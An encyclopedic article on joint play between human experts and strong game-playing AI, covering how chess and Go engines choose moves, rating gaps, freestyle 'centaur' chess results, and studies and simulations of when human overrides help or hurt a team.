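# Joint play between human experts and strong game-playing AI

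## The games, the programs and the ways of sharing a decision

In joint play between human experts and game-playing AI, a person and a program share the decisions of one side. A grandmaster may consult a chess program before each move, an amateur may play Go with a program as partner, or a person may play on a video-game team whose other members are programs. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, introduced the best-known form in 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. These arrangements are most instructive when the program is much stronger than the person, because it is then far from obvious what the person adds.

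Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) are contests between two sides with every piece in view, and the best programs now beat the best people in all three. Other games require cooperation. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret. In the video game Overcooked, players run a kitchen together, and in Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map.

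Joint play appeals to researchers partly because they can check the decisions afterwards. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of related chess studies, argue that few fields, like chess, combine formal rules, mature human expertise, programs far above human level and decisions whose quality an outsider can verify. The evidence comes from tournaments, human experiments and simulations, which have different weaknesses. Tournaments have real players with something at stake, but the organisers rarely control what computers people bring. Human experiments control the conditions but usually include few strong players. Simulations replace the person with a program that imitates human moves, which allows thousands of games, but the results are only as good as the imitation.

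### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a board game. Many strong engines combine a neural network with search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a list of proposals. It also estimates the expected score, which is the average result from that position, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Search looks ahead by following a promising line of moves to a new position, using the network to evaluate it, and correcting the estimates of the moves that led there. After repeating this many times, the engine usually plays the move it has visited most.

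The engine has to divide its visits between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly examined. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which many later engines build, does this by choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the probability from the network, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Suppose there are two candidates, 36 visits so far, and c = 1. Move A has P = 0.8, 31 visits and an average of 0.50. Move B has P = 0.2, 5 visits and an average of 0.58. The formula gives A about 0.65 and B 0.78, so the next visit goes to B, even though the network at first much preferred A. In this way search can overturn the network's first impression.

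Stockfish uses its network only to evaluate positions, and hand-written rules decide which moves to examine first. Its search drops a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already found. The network is small and fast, and the Stockfish team says version 18 exceeds 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

Strong play does not always require search. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2024 experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on engine-annotated positions, and the network reached grandmaster level without explicit search.

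What an engine learns depends on whether it trains by self-play or on human games. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and uses no human games. Its network learns to predict, from each position, the moves that search preferred and the eventual result. The improved network then plays the next batch of games, and the process repeats. In training on human games, the network learns to predict the move a person made, good or bad. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only self-play and after three days of training beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

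An engine trained by self-play estimates the result of a game as if both sides will keep playing roughly as well as it does. A position it rates as winning may therefore be too difficult for a weaker human partner who has to make the next move.

Four engines recur in the research:

- Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers maintain, and it has won most of the major engine championships of recent years.
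- Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine on the AlphaZero pattern, with a network that proposes moves and a search of the kind described above. Volunteers supply the computing power for its self-play.
- KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, plays Go. It also learns by self-play, and it estimates the final margin in points as well as the chance of winning.
- Maia is a human-like chess engine. McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as a set of networks, each of which predicts the moves of online players in a particular band of strength. It normally plays without search, since search would correct the very mistakes it is meant to reproduce.

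Stockfish and Leela are less independent than their designs suggest. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. A player therefore learns somewhat less when the two programs agree than when two unrelated experts do.

### Ratings and the present gap

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength that rise and fall with results. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

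expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a player who is 100 rating points weaker, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, so the expected score is 1/2.78, or 0.36 per game. With a 400-point gap it is 1/11, or 0.09. With an 800-point gap it is 1/101, or just under 0.01, which is about one point in a hundred games. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so that point could come from one win or two draws.

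Magnus Carlsen topped the human list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. The usual reference for engines is CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against each other. Its main list for ordinary chess gave Stockfish about 3650 in November 2026. Taken at face value, the 846-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.008 per game, or roughly three draws in 200 games.

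Human and CCRL ratings should be compared with caution, because human ratings come from games between humans and CCRL ratings from games between engines, with almost nothing to tie the two scales together. Even among engines, a rating depends on the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and at 3829 on a list that uses another set of shuffled starts. Leela is practically level with Stockfish on the Fischer random list, at 4080.

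The best chess engines are stronger than the best human players. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Engines have become much stronger since then and are still improving. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points from version 18 to version 19, and a 44-point lead gives the newer version an expected score of 0.56 against the older one.

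Go players have a more tangible way to estimate a difference in strength, which is to count the handicap stones needed to make a game even. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the side with more territory wins. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board before White's first move. Amateurs traditionally allow one stone for each rank between them.

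In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo. 이 (2026) announced it as the first with a two-stone handicap, in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points at the start, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

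The gap in Go looks like about two stones under the conditions of that match, which favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Three games is also a small sample. In March 2016 the handicap went the other way, and the Go program Zen needed three stones to beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi.

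羊城晚报 reports that when the engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human opponent is almost certain that the engine has a reply ready, so strong players tend to avoid the fight and protect their lead. The engine's reputation influences the human's choice before the human has worked out whether the move is sound, which is relevant to joint play too.

### When a team is better than its members

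A claim that a human and an engine play "better together" can mean at least three things. The team may do better than the human alone, better than the engine alone, or better than both. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate them with a little notation. Let P(H) be the performance of the human, P(A) that of the program and P(H+A) that of the team, all on the same measure. The benefit to the human is

P(H+A) − P(H)

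and the synergy is

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

that is, the amount by which the team exceeds its best member. Suppose that against the same opponents a human would score 0.10 per game, an engine 0.60 and the two together 0.55. The human has gained 0.45 from the help. The synergy is −0.05, and the team would have done better to send the human home.

A team should be compared with its stronger member, because a team that outperforms only the weaker one may be no better than the stronger one playing alone. Much confusion comes from comparing a team only with its human member, since adding almost any decent engine will produce an improvement. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered human–AI experiments well beyond games and found that, on average, the combinations outperformed the humans alone but not the better of the two partners.

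Many well-known games cannot show whether a human and an engine play better together than alone, because a comparison is missing. In August 2014 Nakamura, with help from an older version of the engine Rybka, scored half a point in two games against Stockfish 5. Without games by Nakamura alone and by Rybka alone on the same terms, the result is not evidence for or against synergy.

Small synergies are also hard to detect. A team 20 Elo points stronger than its engine has an expected score of 0.529 against it. Without draws, this edge would take about 1,200 games to reach twice the standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck. Frequent draws reduce the number to hundreds, but few people will play that many serious games for an experiment. This may be one reason the evidence is thin. Of the 84 groups of studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, only seven evaluated synergy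 between humans and AI.

Cooperative games need different comparisons, because nobody can play Hanabi alone. The natural baselines are a pair of humans and a program paired with a copy of itself.

### Five ways of sharing a decision

The partners can divide the decisions in several ways, and the division affects how much harm or good either of them can do.

| Way of sharing | Example | Who holds the final decision |
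|---|---|---|
| The human chooses after advice | In advanced chess, Kasparov's 1998 format, a player looks at an engine's analysis and then moves | The human, on every move |
| The partners alternate moves | In pair Go, a person and a program take turns placing stones for their side | Whoever has the turn; the other cannot take the stone back |
| The partners split each move into two choices | In hand-and-brain chess, the "brain" names a type of piece and the "hand" picks a move with it | The hand, within the limits the brain has set |
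| Each partner controls its own character | In Overcooked, a person and a program each steer one cook in a shared kitchen | Each partner for its own character, and nobody for the team |
| One partner may interrupt the other | A program plays a game of chess while a person watches and may replace a move before it counts | The partner with the right to interrupt |

Real games do not always fit one row. Freestyle chess extends the advice format to teams with several people and several engines. Hanabi and Diplomacy come closest to separate characters, since each player acts only with their own cards or country, though much in both games depends on what the players manage to tell each other. Interruption can also come from the program, which lets a person play and steps in only to prevent a blunder.

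In the advice format, a human who accepts every suggestion scores what the engine would have scored. If the team does worse than the engine, the cause must be the human's overrides (decisions to play something else) or how the human handled the clock and the software. The same holds for a person who watches a program and never interrupts. Pair Go and hand-and-brain chess don't give the human this option, because the weaker partner has to make some of the decisions and the stronger one has to accept them.

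A floor does not guarantee any gain above it. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that as an engine pulls further ahead, the human has fewer chances to improve on its choice of move but just as many chances to spoil it. They allow that the human may still be useful elsewhere, for example in selecting and configuring the engines. Having the final decision also does not guarantee much influence on the game, since a player can simply copy the engine on every move. In hand-and-brain chess, the brain can rule out the best move by naming the wrong piece, even though it never has the final decision.

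## A human chooses with an engine's advice

Kasparov first tried the advice format in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. They played six games, and each player had an hour per game. Both had a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the games they could also search a database of about a million past games. The Independent (1998) reported that Topalov won the first game but Kasparov led 2½–1½ after four. The match ended 3–3.

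A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributes the difference to the engines, which removed his advantage in calculation by letting both players check every idea for tactical mistakes. Kasparov then won a five-minute playoff, which was too fast for anyone to consult a computer. Polhill (1998), in *CHESS*, a newspaper column that called the match "utterly futile", noted that the playoff repeated the first 21 moves of the match's opening game, which Kasparov had lost with an engine's help. These are very few games, but they fit the idea that engines reduce the differences between players.

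León hosted further events of this kind. Viswanathan Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and Vladimir Kramnik beat him in 2002. All these players were among the best in the world, so the events could not show whether a weaker player might benefit more from an engine than a stronger one.

### The freestyle tournaments

Freestyle chess dropped nearly all restrictions on a team's size and equipment, and teams played from home over the internet. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele sponsored the main series, the eight PAL/CSS tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. Engines could also enter alone, so these tournaments provide better evidence than León of what the people added.

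Two copies of the program Hydra entered the first event, in June 2005, running on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware. Both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). A copy of Fritz playing without human help reached the quarter-finals, where a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

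The winning team, ZackS, was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. Many spectators had suspected that Kasparov was behind the team. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that in the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½–1½. Some of their opponents were rated 1000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent scores about one point in 300 games.

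### How ZackS chose its moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, mostly running the engines Fritz 8 and Shredder 8, and occasionally consulted Junior 7 and Gambit Tiger.

The pair did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tested one line of the Sicilian Defence, the Sozin, in hundreds of games on the part of the server where engines play each other. The pair saved it for the third game of the final, after two draws. They had also prepared a pawn advance on move 16 that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier, in a position that the opening books rated as fine for Black. When they played it, they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, because the clock added seconds for each move. Dobrov had been spending at least two or three minutes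 on each move and had about 54 minutes left.

Once their preparation ran out, they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer. Some came from experience with similar positions, and others were moves the engines agreed on. Each man analysed different candidates. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each program tended to judge particular types of position. They also followed important lines further than the engines had, because an engine can miss a decisive event just beyond the depth where it stops searching.

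Comparing engines helps a team decide where to spend its time. If two programs evaluate the same move very differently, at least one is wrong, and the position deserves a closer look. Economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution blog post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) singles this out among four ways a person can improve on an engine. The person could also steer the search towards promising lines, decide when the engine should search longer and when it should move at once, or prepare a trap against an opposing program with a known opening repertoire.

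Cramton and Stephen also overrode the engines in the third game of the final. On move 23, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair moved their queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later. They won, but Stephen thought Black might have been lost in practice by move 18, so the win is weak evidence that the queen move was better.

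At other times the method failed. Two people and several engines can produce more analysis than anyone can absorb in a couple of minutes. In an earlier match, against a player called Rentner2, they could not work out the consequences of a knight sacrifice in time, chose a bad move and probably had a losing position. In the next game they had the better position but argued over how to continue and lost their advantage.

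### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from the 2005 result that weak players with a machine and a good process can outperform a strong computer playing alone and, more surprisingly, strong players with a machine and a worse process. He credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position.

The final is weak evidence for this claim. Only one of its four games had a winner, and two exactly equal sides that draw half their games will each win a four-game match about 36% of the time. The claim is also close to circular, because nobody measured the quality of anyone's process, and the main sign that ZackS had a better one is that they won. To test the claim, researchers would have to give players of different strengths the same computers and assign them different written procedures, which is impossible in a tournament where everything is allowed.

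The "weak human" in the claim also needs some qualification. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess without computers, but they were unusually good at preparing openings for engine-assisted play and knew their programs' faults unusually well.

Some specialists did well repeatedly in later events. ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified again for the final in the eighth tournament, in 2008, as one of several experts on the engine Rybka. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka and was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, won two of the eight events. Powerful hardware could also win. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that a team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, a year after Hydra's early exit from the first.

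### Whether strong players made strong centaurs

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) used many more games to examine how much human strength matters. They collected data from the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, identified 112 participants who were members of the world chess federation, and added these players' ordinary tournament games since 2000. The main analysis covers 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In the engine games the program chose the moves alone, but a person had selected and tuned it.

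In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in this group) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur chess, the same rating difference did not improve the chance of winning and reduced the chance of losing by only about two percentage points. The rating of a player's engine made no detectable difference, probably because everyone could get a top engine cheaply or for free.

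Earlier results in centaur chess predicted later ones. A player one standard deviation better on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. The measure had no relationship with ordinary chess strength. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of these tournaments. Ten of the 12 had studied computing or data science and worked in the field. Only six had an official chess rating, and they averaged 1,994, far below grandmaster level.

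Strong players left centaur events over time, and the average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Their departure does not seem to explain the findings, because the 2005 average was close to the same group's average in ordinary chess, and the findings held when Krakowski and colleagues analysed only the first four years. They also checked a measure that does not depend on past results, the number of different engines a player had used in tournaments. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

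This is good evidence that ordinary chess strength transferred poorly to centaur play, which is the most surprising part of Kasparov's claim. It is weaker evidence that process explains who won, because the analysis accounts for the engine's type and rating but not for the computer it ran on or the quality of the opening preparation. A player with an expensive computer would probably do well year after year, and those results would raise the player's measured centaur skill.

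This comparison also can't show whether the humans improve on the engine, because Krakowski and colleagues compared centaur teams with other centaur teams. Some people can be consistently better than others at centaur chess even if none of them improves on the engine. Suppose an engine alone would score 0.60 against a given field, one person's overrides bring it down to 0.58, and another's bring it down to 0.50. The first person will keep beating the second, mostly by overriding the engine less, and the statistics will show a stable human skill.

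### Freestyle teams and engines of the same period

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the teams directly with engines in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014). The paper estimated ratings from the quality of the moves instead of the results. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated all the reasonable moves in each position, and a statistical model found the rating that best matched the players' choices. The freestyle games came from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS tournaments. The engine games came from matches that a testing group ran in 2007–08 and from a 2013 engine championship.

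| Games | Estimated rating | Range (two standard errors each way) | Rating using moves 1–60 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 (129 games) | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 (84 games) | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 (90 games) | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

The teams' estimated rating is 121 points higher than that of the engines of their time, which, taken at face value, means an expected score of 0.67 against them. But the engines' games lasted much longer, and their late moves lowered their estimated rating. When Regan and colleagues left out everything after move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, or an expected score of 0.58. A 56-point lead would be unusual by chance, though less so than the full figures suggest.

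The people may not account for all of the lead. The testing group ran its engines on ordinary personal computers, while a freestyle team could use several machines and engines at once. A fairer opponent would have been the same machines with a simple rule for combining their advice. Freestyle organisers did not provide one, and researchers have since used simulated teams to make such comparisons.

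The choice of analysing engine is another weak point, since many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka and might score well simply because their moves resembled the analysing engine's. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) therefore used Stockfish 4, which did not exist when the games took place. The paper ranked 850 freestyle performances together with 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when ranked by average error, the average value lost per move according to Stockfish.

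The two rankings probably differ because the teams played a different kind of chess. Regan and colleagues call a position forcing when one move is clearly better than the others, so that any strong player will tend to find the engine's first choice. Their model predicted that a player rated 3050 would choose that move 65.0% of the time in positions from the freestyle finals, but only 59.5% in positions from the engine games. The gap shrank but remained when they left out moves after the 60th. So the teams agreed with Stockfish more often partly because they had steered their games into more forcing positions.

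Regan and colleagues conclude that human control brought games to a crisis earlier than engines alone would have. They see this as a general human preference for settling things early, even where keeping more options open would be better. The cause could also be practical, since a person who has to approve each move may find it easier to judge an engine's advice when the consequences are concrete and close.

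The third row of the table shows that by 2013, engines alone played at about the level the best freestyle teams had reached five years earlier. Regan and colleagues wrote that the difference between teams and engines "does not survive to today". But this compares new engines with old teams, and a team in 2013 would have had the new engines too. They therefore looked at a freestyle event that the company InfinityChess began in February 2014. Their preliminary analysis found that humans still made the games more forcing, but did not find that the teams played better than current engines alone.

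### The shrinking human contribution

In June 2007 a 32-processor engine called Mission Control, playing without human help, came first among 112 participants in the qualifier for the sixth PAL/CSS event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rajlich's team won the final and three more centaur teams finished half a point behind, partly thanks to their prepared openings. At that point an unaided engine could beat most centaur teams, though the best ones were still ahead of it.

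Ten years later that had changed as well. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, an InfinityChess event with $20,000 in prizes, an engine entered as Zor finished first and the best centaur came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the 2014 analysis.

Cowen's post explains why the human's opportunities shrank. As engines improved, they needed less help choosing which lines to examine and managing the clock, and they became harder to trap in the opening. Disagreements between engines remained useful for longer, but a person had to search deeper to find a serious one and then decide which program to trust. That decision was easier when programs had well-known faults, such as Deep Blue's trouble with blocked pawns. A person has very little basis for choosing between two nearly perfect engines.

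How much a person adds depends heavily on the time available. Marginal Revolution summarises a discussion on a forum for Rybka users, where some participants thought that by 2013 people no longer added anything at 90 minutes per game but still helped when they had a day for each move. At 30 or 60 seconds per game, they thought, people had stopped helping much earlier. These were enthusiasts' opinions, and Cowen said the matter needed systematic testing. They are plausible, though, because checking a stronger player's idea takes time, and a person without it can only accept the idea or guess.

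Correspondence chess gives the human the most time. Players have days for each move, and a single event can last for years. The major organisations allow engines. In 2005 Nickel played a correspondence match against Hydra, then one of the strongest chess computers, over many months, winning two games and drawing the third. The Italian player Eros Riccio later won 14 consecutive world championships on one correspondence server. His opponents could use engines too, so he was evidently contributing something they were not, though better hardware may explain part of his success.

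Draws have made such differences harder to see. Among the players Krakowski and colleagues followed, 39% of ordinary games were drawn, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. By 2015 Nickel was writing about the "draw problem" in correspondence chess. If both engines can hold the position, a better idea from either human may not change the result. A high draw rate could therefore mean that the humans add nothing or that their improvements are too small to win games.

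Top correspondence events can be close even when shuffled starting positions limit opening preparation. The final of one Fischer random world cup, in which seven players each met every opponent twice, ran from August 2022 to June 2026. It had three tie-breaks, beginning with the number of wins. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that an additional tie-break was necessary and that the organisers added a fourth, which favoured the lower-rated player. Iurii Koshmak won the final.

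Some correspondence players say they still help their engines. In 2016 Tim, a contributor to an academic mailing list, cited an interview with the Croatian player Leonardo Ljubičić to argue that humans could contribute in correspondence play. This is credible because engines still misjudge certain kinds of position, and a player with several days can look for them. But players' own impressions are weak evidence, because they remember the moves on which they corrected the engine and rarely find out how it would have done alone.

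Go professionals have also played alongside programs, though not always in this format. In one Chinese series of four 16-player tournaments, women professionals partnered with the program Tianrang. In the forum discussion *AI assistance*, Fairbairn asked whether the players saw candidate moves and winning chances, as in advanced chess. Another member replied that the format was pair Go and that referees placed the program's stones in the later rounds, so the professionals could not leave every move to the program.

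### Centaur chess as a model for work

People outside chess took up the freestyle story because it suggested what might happen to their own jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Silberzahn, 2018), a business essay, treats it as a lasting model. It argues that companies will compete on how well they combine people with machines, and warns readers that their next competitor will be a person who does this better. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, spoke in 2016 of "centaur warfighting". Kasparov said in 2017 that with the right operator a centaur team could still outperform the best computers. In 2018 the writer James Bridle went further, claiming that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. His claim was already out of date as a description of tournament chess.

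Krakowski and colleagues make the most careful case for the lasting model. They argue that when everyone can buy the same engine, it gives nobody an advantage, so the remaining differences come from how people use it. The people who use it well need not be the former experts. They also accept that chess is an extreme case, because its rules and goals are fixed and engines can replace human playing skill completely. In business, goals conflict, circumstances change and data may be scarce. They cite perfumers, who still work alongside data scientists because a machine cannot smell a fragrance or predict the emotions it will cause.

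This argument makes sense, but little of it comes from chess. It depends on the person having information or abilities that the machine lacks. In chess, the player and the engine have the same information about the board and the rules define winning, so the person could contribute only judgement, and engines surpassed human judgement. Whether the same happens in another job depends on how much of that job resembles choosing a move.

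Cowen's post presents centaur chess as a passing phase. Its hypothetical example is someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans and adds real value for thirteen years. Each year this person takes longer to find an improvement, until none are left. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes him as saying in February 2026 that for 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, a human checking a computer's output could beat any human or computer alone. He expects the equivalent period in software engineering to be much shorter.

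At tournament speeds, the chess evidence favours this second reading. Deep Blue's win in 1997 and the 2014 analysis by Regan and colleagues are 17 years apart, which is within Amodei's range, although the only good measurements of a human advantage come from 2007 and 2008. Correspondence chess may be an exception, but no clean comparison exists.

People in a centaur team may also be slow to notice that they have stopped helping. Suppose an engine scores 0.60 against a fixed set of opponents and the team scores 0.65. Some years later, a new engine scores 0.80 against them and the team scores 0.78. The team has improved a lot, so its members would have to test the engine alone to discover that it scores two more points per hundred games without them.

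## Deciding whose move to play when partners disagree

Since copying the engine only matches its score, anything the human adds over the board has to come from overrides.

### What an override is worth

Let Q(s, m) be the team's expected score if it plays move m in position s and then carries on as this particular team normally does. An override changes the team's expected score by

Q(s, human move) − Q(s, engine move)

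The assumption about later play matters because an engine's evaluation assumes engine-quality moves for the rest of the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine rates its attacking move at 0.70 and the human's quiet move at 0.62. If the human has to play the next few moves alone, the team might score 0.50 after the attacking move and 0.58 after the quiet one, so overriding the engine gains 0.08 even though the engine's evaluation is correct for its own play. If the human instead goes back to copying the engine, the team's later play is almost the engine's, so the engine's evaluation is close to the correct Q. This reason for overriding is therefore weak in the advice format and stronger where the weaker partner has to make some of the later moves.

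Another invented example shows why it matters how often the human is right. The partners disagree 100 times, and a point is one hundredth of a game's score. The human's move is better in 5 cases, gaining 10 points each time, and worse in the other 95, losing 4 points each time. If the human always overrode the AI, the pair would gain 50 points and lose 380, a net loss of 330.

If p is the chance that the human is right, a single override pays when

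10p > 4(1 − p), or p > 4/14, about 29%

In general, if a good override gains G and a bad one loses L, the probability p that an override is good has to exceed L/(G + L). The human can be wrong most of the time and still help, as long as bad overrides lose little compared with what good ones gain. But the human in the example is right in only 5% of disagreements, so to help, they have to pick out cases where the chance is about six times as high as usual.

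A human who catches the engine's mistakes can still lose points by overriding too many of its sound moves. For example, a human who overrides the engine 10 times and is right in 4 of them gains 16 points, while one who overrides it 20 times and catches all five of its mistakes loses 10 points, because the 15 false alarms lose 60.

Nobody at the board knows p. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that researchers can measure synergy only afterwards, once they have the right answers. A team's good record may justify some confidence in it, but does not show the human whom to believe about the next move.

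### A simulated team with a manager

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this choice in a simulation. Maia, the human-like engine, took the human's place with a network rated 1900. Its partner was a Leela network of about the same strength, and neither used search. When they proposed different moves, a separate program, the manager, decided whose to play. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a weak setting, starting from each of 500 opening positions once with each colour.

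| Who chose the moves | Score | Change from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −0.05 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | |
| Expert manager, search depth 1 | 0.4775 | +0.08 |
| Expert manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 | +0.10 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +0.14 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +0.40 |

Every manager in the table produced synergy, but a random choice between the two proposals did not. Its score fell between those of the two partners.

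The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluated both proposals and chose the one it rated higher. Choosing its own moves at search depth 15, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent. As a manager, it scored at most 0.501, and a search depth of 1 was enough for most of the improvement.

Shoresh and Loewenstein think more chess knowledge soon stopped helping because of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others know. The expert used the wrong Q in the formula above because it rated each proposal as if the expert itself, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the later moves. Maia and Leela might not find the idea that made a proposal strong.

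To build the trained manager, the researchers played out both proposals for each disagreement in its training games, with the current manager settling all later disagreements. They then trained a new manager on the outcomes and repeated the process. This estimates the right Q because the team's own later play produces the outcomes. The trained manager received only the position as input, not the two proposed moves, yet its gain over Maia alone corresponds to about 100 Elo points.

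It is hard to describe what the network learned. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to attacked pieces than to safe ones, so it had learned some chess from the results. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it predicted Maia's or Leela's moves. It tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces and fewer attacking moves, but each tendency was weak. A second network given only such features still scored 0.47. A simple weighted sum of the features failed because, after training, it chose the same partner every time. Freestyle players reported knowing which positions their programs misjudged, but if the relative advantages of modern engines and people are this complicated, a player may have trouble turning them into usable rules.

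At each disagreement, the oracle manager played out both moves against the actual opponent, with the stronger partner making the team's remaining moves. It then went back and chose the move that had led to the better result, which no manager could do during a real game.

The oracle's score probably overstates how much relative advantage there was to find. Suppose two moves are equally good and each wins half the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees both results in advance can pick a winner three times out of four, although neither partner had the better move. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe 0.799 as a lower bound because their oracle followed only one continuation per move. But it is a lower bound on what perfect foresight could achieve, and some of that comes from knowing which games will turn out well.

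### Why the synergy vanished in unequal teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein then gave the same Maia three successively stronger Leela partners. They strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the smallest gap between Maia and Leela, both managers still achieved synergy, but now the expert did better than the trained manager. With the two larger gaps, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The oracle still achieved considerable synergy in all three teams.

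The oracle seldom chose Maia's move in these teams, which suggests that the weaker partner had only a few useful contributions to make, each with large consequences. Such moves are hard to identify from game results because single games vary so much. If Maia's move has an expected score 0.10 higher than Leela's in an even position, and there are no draws, it takes about 200 pairs of playouts for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A manager can also learn from similar positions, but it must work out which ones are similar, and nearly all its other examples favour Leela.

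No people took part in this study. Maia matches a human's move more than half the time, and in these games it showed some typical human preferences, such as for captures and checks. But a person can also question a proposal, analyse it further or ask the engine about an alternative. The trained managers were also specific to their partners and opponent, so they would need retraining for a new engine.

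Real centaur teams have a further difficulty because the human is both the weaker partner and the manager. The simulated expert was a stronger player than either partner, yet its choices produced no synergy in the more unequal teams. A human manager is far weaker than a modern engine and would presumably find it harder to recognise the few moves that matter.

### When the stronger player does the correcting

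Overriding is much easier for the stronger partner. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) simulated a kind of cheating in which a strong engine watches a game and tells White what to play on a few moves. Both players were copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, and the helper was Stockfish at its highest rated setting, 3190. White's score averaged 0.515 over a million games without help.

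| Interventions allowed | At random moments | When the gain passes a fixed threshold | When acting now beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |

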